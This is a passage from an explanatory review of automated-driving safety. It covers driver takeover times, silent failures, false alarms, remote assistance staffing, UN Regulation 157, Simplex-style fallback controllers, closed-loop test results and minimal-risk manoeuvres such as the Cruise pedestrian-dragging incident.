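The estimate is probably too pessimistic for short lead times, because drivers act faster when danger is close. They took over in 2.25 seconds on average in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in those with little urgency. In one experiment with a 60-second countdown, they took 19.8 seconds on average. Average takeover times therefore partly reflect how long drivers chose to wait.

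The car also needs room to stop. Braking at 5 metres per second squared takes 19 metres from 50 km/h and 130 metres from 130 km/h. To stop before a stationary obstacle, a driver with the average takeover time needs a warning 4.1 seconds before it at 50 km/h and 6.3 seconds before it at 130 km/h.

### Phones, closed eyes and a clumsy first move

Holding a device added 1.33 seconds to the average takeover time. A car at 130 km/h covers 48 metres in that extra time. A visual task that left the hands free added only 0.29 seconds. Having the eyes closed added 1.19 seconds, but that figure comes from five studies at most. Closed eyes are also an imperfect guide to sleepiness, which Zhang and colleagues could not analyse because many studies did not record it.

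Drivers were one second faster at their second takeover in an experiment than at their first. A driver who rarely has to take over may respond more like a first-timer every time. Nearly all the studies used simulators, and only five used a real car.

In a handful of studies, drivers took over 1.41 seconds faster after a sound or vibration than after a purely visual request. Reviews differ on how much any alert helps. Zhang and colleagues found that a request shortened take-over time by 0.58 seconds on average, about a fifth of the overall mean, while *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, gives a reduction of 64.7%.

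Takeover time ends with the driver's first action, even if that action is a bad one, such as looking up from a phone and braking hard without noticing the lorry close behind. To act well, the driver has to understand the scene, choose a response and move hands and feet into position. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues summarise found that drivers with more time took over later but better. It concluded that less than seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver, and another review considered ten seconds adequate. By those standards, even the warning from Kuhn's predictor is at the lower limit.

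### When the car doesn't ask for help

In a silent failure, the system makes an error but keeps driving and issues no takeover request. It may have missed a pedestrian, or planned a path through one. A failure predictor could warn the driver of some silent failures, but the driver would still have to notice the rest.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested whether a display on the windscreen could help. They recruited 48 drivers aged 23 to 42 for a moving simulator and assigned each to one of four displays, by day or by night:

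- The baseline had no added information.
- The perception display drew labelled boxes around the objects the system had detected.
- The plan display drew the car's intended path for the next three to five seconds, with a shaded area for its stopping distance.
- The combined display showed both.

Each driver faced six silent failures. In three, a hazard such as a construction zone was in plain view. In the other three, a hazard such as a pedestrian behind a parked car was hidden at first. During a failure, the box around the hazard was missing, the planned path ran into the hazard, or both.

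According to the paper's summary, the drivers took over in 186 of 218 events, although 48 drivers with six events each would have had 288. The choice of display had no statistically significant direct effect on whether they took over, but this is weak evidence that displays don't help, because the study had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect.

The conditions on the road mattered more. Drivers took control 1.06 seconds earlier when the hazard was visible from the start, and 0.59 seconds later at night than by day.

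The perception display raised drivers' ratings of their own awareness by 0.61 points over the baseline (the average rating was 5.2). The combined display had a smaller effect, perhaps because it was cluttered. Drivers with higher ratings took over more often, and Wang, He and colleagues conclude that displays help by improving awareness. But drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew whether they had caught the failure, so success may have raised their ratings. The paper also reports lower awareness at night in its results but higher awareness at night in its discussion.

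Even the success rate is generous, because the simulator counted any steering movement beyond 10 degrees, or any press of the brake past a tenth of its travel, as a takeover and then skipped the rest of the event. On average, drivers acted 1.1 seconds before the collision would have happened, although the hazard or a clue to it had been visible for at least eight seconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels 15 metres in 1.1 seconds but needs 19 metres to stop with firm braking, so some drivers counted as successful might have crashed. The drivers had also practised a silent failure beforehand, so they knew what to expect.

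### False alarms and too much trust

Drivers who get many false alarms may start to ignore the real ones, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Drivers with a usually reliable alarm may instead assume that they are safe whenever it is silent. Tests of failure predictors have rarely included a driver, so they can't show how strong either effect would be.

BMW's best model would give an estimated 54 false alarms an hour. If each one made the driver look up for five seconds, they would take up four and a half minutes of every hour. A Level 2 driver should be watching the road anyway, but at Level 3 an alarm every 67 seconds would defeat the purpose of the automation, and asking for a full takeover each time would be worse.

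A quiet early alert may therefore suit an imprecise predictor better than a takeover request would. In a few of the studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, drivers who could anticipate a request responded 0.54 seconds faster. It is not known whether they would still respond faster after dozens of false alerts.

There is indirect evidence that drivers may trust the car too much. They took an average of 2.14 seconds to take over in experiments where they had to monitor the road, and 2.80 seconds where the car did the monitoring. In the silent-failure experiment, the plan display raised trust by 15.5 points over the baseline and the combined display by 20.8, on a scale where scores ran from 0 to 91. Drivers gave these ratings just after the car had failed to deal with a hazard, and the displays did not significantly increase how often they took over.

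A good predictor could make driving less safe if the driver relies on it and pays less attention. Suppose, hypothetically, that an attentive driver without a predictor prevents 80% of failures. A new predictor warns of 75% of failures, about SRP's event recall on UniAD, and the driver prevents 90% of those. If the driver now prevents none of the failures that come without a warning, the share prevented falls to 67.5%.

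| Driver's behaviour | Prevented after a warning | Prevented without a warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No predictor | – | 80% | 80% |
| Predictor, driver keeps watching | 67.5% | 20% | 87.5% |
| Predictor, driver mostly stops watching | 67.5% | 5% | 72.5% |

In the last row, the driver notices only a fifth of the failures that come without a warning, and would have to notice half of them to break even. A test that measures only the predictor's recall can't reveal this loss.

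### The legal takeover period

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the rules for automated lane-keeping systems, which drive on roads without pedestrians or cyclists and with a barrier between opposing traffic. The current version, the "01 series", took effect in January 2023 and raised the top speed from 60 to 130 km/h.

The system hands over control by issuing a "transition demand". If the driver does not respond, the system must perform a minimal-risk manoeuvre. The minimum wait before the manoeuvre is usually ten seconds from the start of the demand, except in severe failures. A car at 130 km/h covers 361 metres in ten seconds.

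None of the predictors gives ten seconds of warning. The rule also assumes that the system can keep driving safely until the driver takes over, but a failure predictor warns that it may be unable to. A ten-second handover is too slow for a collision two seconds away. It suits problems that the car can detect from a distance, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, both of which the regulation lists as reasons to ask the driver to take over.

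The regulation also requires built-in screens to stop showing films or other distractions when the demand begins, but this requirement does not cover a phone in the driver's hand.

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global regulation for fully automated driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle rules, lists it as Regulation No. 185. *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) would exempt lane-keeping systems approved under the new regulation from Regulation No. 157.

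### Help from a distance

A driverless car can request advice from a remote assistant. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). They do not watch the cars continuously. When a car sends a request, an assistant might check whether a passenger has left something behind or suggest a path around an obstacle. The car keeps control and can reject the advice.

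Other companies set different limits on what remote staff may do, according to their letters to US Senator Edward Markey. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, allows its remote staff only to give information or advice. Tesla lets remote staff drive a car as a last resort, at no more than 10 mph.

Waymo's median one-way signal delay is 150 milliseconds to its US centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad, during which a car at 50 km/h moves two to three and a half metres. The whole exchange, including the remote assistant's decision, takes "a matter of seconds" on average. Waymo says in its letter that requests are not designed to help with real-time collision avoidance. Remote assistants can therefore help a car that has stopped or can wait, but not one about to crash.

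Remote assistants can also be wrong. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report critical of the industry, Markey's office cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The car could reject bad advice, but it relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant. All seven companies the office questioned refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene.

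Connecting a failure predictor to this service would create a staffing problem. Waymo's cars drive four million miles each week, so at an average of 20 mph, about 1,200 of them would be on the road at a time. If each car sent 54 false alarms an hour, each of the 70 assistants would receive a request every four seconds.

### The San Francisco power cut

Companies also set staffing levels on the assumption that cars will not all need help at once. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but the surge in requests created a backlog, and waiting cars added to the congestion.

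The city's transportation authority confirms the surge and reports more serious effects. More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes, according to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, and people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. Axios's *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also disrupted mobile networks, though Waymo's account attributes the delays to the number of requests.

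If 1,500 cars ask for help at once and 70 assistants spend 30 seconds on each, the last car waits almost 11 minutes. More staff would shorten the queue, but Waymo also chose to reduce the number of requests by giving its cars information about power cuts, so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively.

Failure predictors could cause the same kind of surge. If darkness, snow or a software update raised the risk score in every car at once, all their requests would arrive together.

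## What can the car do by itself when a failure is predicted?

A car can respond to a predicted failure by slowing down, choosing another plan, switching to a simpler controller, stopping in its lane or pulling over. In simulation, automatic responses have prevented many collisions, including more than half in some tests. But when a system could only brake or reject plans, the car often made less progress. Most of these systems check whether the policy's current plan is dangerous and do not predict that the policy will fail, so their results are only indirect evidence of what a failure predictor could achieve.

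### From slowing down to pulling over

The table lists the responses from mildest to most severe, with rough times for a car at 50 km/h. The times are based on a 0.4-second delay before the brakes act, deceleration of 2 m/s² to slow down and 4 m/s² to stop, and three seconds for a lane change.

| Response | Time needed | What must still work |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down to 30 km/h | 3 s | Brakes and speed sensor |
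| Choose another of the policy's plans | About 0.1 s to choose, a few seconds to carry out | The policy's own sensors and perception |
| Switch to a simpler controller | Under 0.1 s to switch, a few seconds to act | Brakes, steering and a reliable list of obstacles |
| Stop in lane | 4 s | Brakes, steering and the car's position in the lane |
| Pull over | 7 s or more | All of these, a view to the side and rear, and a free place to stop |

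When a warning is uncertain, the car can respond mildly, for example by slowing down. A false alarm that slows the car a little does less harm than one that stops it, so if the threshold weighs the harm of false alarms against that of missed failures, the car can slow down at a much lower risk score than it needs for a stop. The car can also switch to another of the policy's plans, as robust imitative planning does, but this helps only if the planning is at fault. If the policy has missed a pedestrian, all its plans may lead the car into the pedestrian.

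*DeepGuard* (Hussain, Ali and Hong, 2021) is an early system with graded responses. Like SelfOracle, it measures how badly an autoencoder rebuilds the camera image. An error above 0.05 counts as abnormal, and above 0.055 the car warns the driver. At 0.059 the car also slows down, and at 0.069 it makes an emergency stop and hands over control.

In the Udacity simulator, DeepGuard's best version predicted 80% to 94% of the failures of three steering networks and raised false alarms in 10% to 15% of safe windows. The cars' responses prevented about nine in ten of these predicted failures, or roughly 71% to 85% of all failures. But a stopped car can't leave the road, and Hussain and colleagues did not measure how much progress the cars lost or how often they stopped unnecessarily.

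### The last moment to switch

Many automatic fallbacks follow the Simplex architecture. A monitor switches between a main controller, which drives well but offers no guarantee, and a simpler backup, whose behaviour has been verified within stated limits. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) traces many later safety systems for cars back to this design.

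The car must switch to the backup while the backup can still succeed. Before each action by the main controller, the monitor checks whether the backup could still keep the car safe afterwards. If not, the backup takes over immediately. This check doesn't require determining whether the main controller is making a mistake, or why.

For a backup that can only brake, R follows from the stopping distance. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*, limit a car's speed with this rule for a stationary obstacle:

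vT + v²/(2a) ≤ d − m.

Here v is the speed, T the delay before braking, a the deceleration, d the distance to the obstacle and m a safety margin. They use a delay of 0.4 seconds, a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared and a margin of 2 metres.

At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, the car covers 5.6 metres during the delay and 24.1 metres while braking. With the margin, the backup must take over at least 31.7 metres, or 2.3 seconds, before the obstacle. The table also covers other speeds and harder braking.

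| Speed | Latest switch, braking at 4 m/s² | Latest switch, braking at 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 14 m or 1.7 s before the obstacle | 10 m or 1.2 s |
| 50 km/h | 32 m or 2.3 s | 20 m or 1.4 s |
| 130 km/h | 179 m or 5.0 s | 98 m or 2.7 s |

Whether a warning comes early enough depends on the speed, the road and the backup. For the UniAD failures that SRP caught, the warning came about 1.5 seconds ahead on average. With that much warning at 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 4 m/s² still hits the obstacle at about 30 km/h, while one that brakes at 8 m/s² stops about three metres short of it. On a slippery road that allows only 2 m/s², the car would need four seconds of warning to stop in time.

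A Simplex monitor protects only against the dangers it checks for. Tsai and Hariri gave a simulated car faulty instructions that were safe in traffic but ruined the trip, for example by sending the car into a restricted area. The car completed 44% of its trips both without a monitor and with a Simplex monitor, which detected none of the faults. With a monitor that also predicted whether the trip could still succeed, it completed 73%. Waymo's cars have made this kind of error on real roads by entering closed freeway lanes, which a monitor that checks only for imminent collisions could miss.

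### Keeping a fallback within reach

Instead of waiting for the last safe moment, a planner can choose only actions that leave a way out. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, build this into model predictive control (MPC), a method that plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Their version works as follows:

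1. Compute a normal plan and a fallback plan that begin with the same action.
2. Accept the pair only if the fallback stays within all safety limits and reaches a safe set of states, called the recovery set, within a fixed number of steps.
3. If the monitor raises no alarm, carry out the shared first action and repeat.
4. If it raises an alarm, follow the fallback plan from the previous step.

The fourth step uses the previous fallback plan because the alarm means the car's perception has become unreliable. The car made that plan while its perception was still good enough, and can carry it out without the failed perception system.

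The researchers prove that if the car starts with a valid pair and no alarm, a valid pair will exist at every later step until an alarm. The car therefore stays within its safety limits before and after the alarm. The proof assumes that the mathematical model covers how the car can move and that the monitor detects perception errors before they exceed what the planner can tolerate, so the guarantee doesn't hold if the alarm is late.

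This method slows the car somewhat even when nothing goes wrong. Suppose a car at 50 km/h plans to steer around a parked lorry, and its only fallback is to brake in its lane. Hu and colleagues' rule requires it to start slowing 32 metres before the lorry and to drive no faster than 43 km/h at 25 metres. An ordinary planner could hold 50 km/h and steer past. If the lane beside the lorry is empty, a second fallback of stopping there would let the car keep more of its speed. AESOP applies the same principle to several recoveries at once.

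### What happened in closed-loop tests

Four recent systems acted on their own warnings during simulated drives, so their tests measured the effect of the response as well as the quality of the warnings.

The system closest to a failure predictor is *Argus* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025). It calculates where the car and other road users will be over the next three seconds, assuming that vehicles keep their current acceleration and steering angle. It enlarges their outlines to allow for error and looks for overlaps. If enough recent checks find a danger, a rule-based controller takes over, and the policy gets control back only after an unbroken run of safe checks. Argus also takes over when the car has stalled.

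Hu and colleagues' system, CLRE, creates up to ten variations on the policy's plan without predicting failure. It rejects any variation that would bring the car within five centimetres of another road user's predicted position. If it rejects them all, the car follows the centre of its route at its current speed and slows when its forward radar detects a close obstacle.

*AutoAgent0* (2026) also rejects bad plans, by comparing each one with the output of a separate object detector. If it rejects every plan, a vision-language model chooses from 15 manoeuvres, such as reversing or passing on the left. A program then works out the path and checks it before the car moves.

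GuardLTF, which Shu, Hong and Guo (2026) present in *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer*, relies mainly on giving the car a better plan. The researchers left the driving policy, LTF, unchanged and trained a second output network to keep the car away from the road edge. While the car is moving, GuardLTF uses this network's plan by default and switches to LTF's plan in certain situations, such as when another vehicle is close. Separate checks can stop the car behind a vehicle or keep it stationary.

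The table compares each policy alone with the same policy under supervision. For GuardLTF, an incident is a scene in which the car left the road or caused a collision. The test had 3,625 five-second scenes.

| System and policy | Collisions or incidents | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Argus on VAD | 10.7 → 5.2 collisions per km | 62% → 84% of the route |
| CLRE on VAD | 8.2 → 5.6 collisions per km | 56% → 72% of the route |
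| AutoAgent0 on SparseDriveV2, checks only | 0.445 → 0.095 collisions per route | 63.4% → 60.0% of routes succeeded |
| AutoAgent0 on SparseDriveV2, complete | 0.445 → 0.145 collisions per route | 63.4% → 83.4% of routes succeeded |
| GuardLTF on LTF, checks only | 103 → 90 incidents | Mean score 0.936 → 0.924 |
| GuardLTF on LTF, complete | 103 → 45 incidents | Mean score 0.936 → 0.957 |

The first two rows use the same policy on the same 220 Bench2Drive routes, but VAD alone had 10.7 collisions per kilometre in one study and 8.2 in the other. The table therefore can't show which system is better.

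Argus's headline result, a 150% average improvement in driving score, is misleading. It combines a 54% gain on Bench2Drive with a 247% gain on a harder set of routes, where the policies scored less than 1 point out of 100 on their own and only about 2 with Argus.

Some of GuardLTF's components were chosen using the 3,625 scenes, so the fall from 103 to 45 may overstate the improvement. On a hidden test set, the distance per incident rose from 0.83 to 2.28 kilometres, which supports the main finding. A simpler version without the final network did even better, at 3.55 kilometres.

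### The cost of intervening

When AutoAgent0 used only checks that reject dangerous plans, it prevented almost four-fifths of collisions, but slightly fewer routes succeeded than before. Adding the separate detector raised success to 74.0% and cut collisions further, to 0.050 per route, but the car still needed to intervene 54 times per kilometre, or about every 18 metres. The recovery manoeuvres reduced interventions to 20 per kilometre and raised success to 83.4%. However, collisions almost tripled, because driving around an obstacle is riskier than waiting behind it.

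Hu and colleagues found the same conflict on 36 routes. When they removed the part of CLRE that rewards progress, collisions fell from 10 to 2, but completed routes fell from 22 to 15. Some of the drop in collisions doesn't reflect safer driving, since a stalled car may never reach the danger. With another policy, DriveTransformer, even the complete CLRE reduced the share of the route driven from 85% to 71%, while collisions fell from 20 to 5 on 11 routes.

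Other methods did worse in *AutoAgent0*'s comparison on 160 routes. The SparseDriveV2 policy succeeded on 63.8% of them on its own. Adding a safe-distance rule lowered success to 55.6%, and slowing down when the policy's own scores showed uncertainty lowered it to 46.3%. An adapted version of AESOP reached 48.8%. *AutoAgent0* used its own implementations of these methods and let them replace the policy's plan only with a higher-scoring one, so a justified request to brake could be overruled. The uncertainty monitor also had to give three warnings in a row before it could act. In one drive its warning didn't last that long, and the car hit a pedestrian.

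It is less clear how often the systems intervene unnecessarily. Argus's takeovers had an F3 score of 0.899, but a system that caught every violation could reach that score even if 53% of its takeovers were unnecessary. CLRE checked the car's plan against only the most likely movement of each other road user, because requiring the car to keep clear of every reasonably likely movement would have raised the share of moments with no acceptable plan from 11% to 23%.

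A check also fails when it relies on the same mistaken perception of the scene as the policy. An earlier version of GuardLTF, without the new output network, had a guard that moved plans back onto the road, but the guard acted in only 27 of the 113 cases in which the car left the road. In most of the others, the policy's own map showed road where there was none. For the same reason, better perception made the other systems more effective. When Argus received exact positions from the simulator, UniAD's success rate rose from 40% to 52%.

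It is hard to prevent failures by adding a rule for each known one. Shu and colleagues derived six small checks from particular incidents. The checks prevented ten incidents in the scenes they came from, but none of the 25 incidents in 1,791 other scenes.

Two of the systems are also too slow for a real car. VAD and CLRE together take about 230 milliseconds per step on the researchers' computer, but the simulator needs a command every 50 milliseconds. AutoAgent0's vision-language model typically takes more than four seconds to choose a recovery, and the simulator pauses meanwhile. A real car at 50 km/h would travel about 65 metres in 4.7 seconds, the median time for one of the models tested.

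### Is a simple planner a sound backup?

Simplex calls for a backup that is simpler and more trustworthy than the main controller. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) provides a useful test of whether a simple planner can fill that role. Look replaced UniAD's learned planner with 16 hand-written ones and kept its perception unchanged. The test covered 436 scenarios in HUGSIM, a simulator that renders realistic camera images.

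Nine of the 16 scored higher than the learned planner, and seven scored lower. The best one searches for a path the car can physically follow, then adjusts speed and steering to avoid the predicted positions of other vehicles. It scored 41.8 out of 100, compared with 32.0 for UniAD's planner. It did especially well with stationary and oncoming cars, but did not improve results against cars that steered towards the automated vehicle, because UniAD did not predict that movement.

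UniAD's planner hit another car in 182 runs. The best textbook planner completed the route in 31 of these runs and also hit a car in 131. Faulty perception may have caused many of the shared crashes, but Look did not repeat the test with perfect perception. A backup that uses the same perception as the policy can therefore prevent some crashes but can't be relied on to prevent most.

The textbook planners also had an easier task than a backup would. They drove from the start of each scenario, at walking pace, whereas a backup would take over in the middle of a dangerous situation. A planner that does well on one test may not do well on another. On nuPlan, where the planners received exact information about the scene, the best planner in HUGSIM did much worse than a simpler one.

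A simple backup isn't necessarily a verified one. Wang, Lu and colleagues give a mathematical guarantee for Argus's backup, but it covers only collisions with the vehicle ahead and assumes that perception and the model of the car's motion are accurate. The backup's formula also treats 20 metres per second squared as comfortable braking, about twice what ordinary tyres can achieve on a dry road, which lets the car approach obstacles faster than it should. Even with exact positions from the simulator, VAD with Argus had 4.1 collisions per kilometre. A real backup needs a guarantee that covers the conditions in which it will have to act.

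### Minimal-risk manoeuvres

If no controller can continue the trip safely, the car's last resort is to stop. SAE's J3016 standard defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A minimal-risk manoeuvre brings the car to this condition. At Levels 4 and 5, the system must be able to do this without a person's help.

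Under UN Regulation No. 157, a car performing this manoeuvre switches on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, normally in its lane and at no more than 4 metres per second squared. Stopping from 130 km/h at that limit takes nine seconds and 163 metres, so a crash two seconds away calls for emergency braking or steering instead.

Stopping can be dangerous, even when it is called a "minimal risk" response. When GuardLTF held a car at a standstill, the vehicle behind ran into it in 76 simulated scenes. That number fell to 39 when the car could creep forward by up to 3.5 metres if the road ahead was clear. The vehicles behind repeated recorded movements and could not brake for the stopped car, so real drivers would probably avoid many of these collisions. Still, being hit from behind is a real danger on a fast road.

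Pulling over can cause harm too. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about six metres at up to 11 km/h, according to the California DMV.

The car's software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and it was programmed to clear the lane after that kind of crash. Exponent, the engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise, found that a side camera had captured the woman's legs but the software had failed to keep track of her. The first stop was the right response, but the second manoeuvre was based on the wrong classification, and the car had no separate check for a person underneath it.

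Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay put after a crash like this one. But a car that stays put after every minor collision can block an ambulance or be hit from behind. A fallback needs to check the traffic behind before it stops the car and, after a collision, to confirm that nobody is beside or under the car before moving it.
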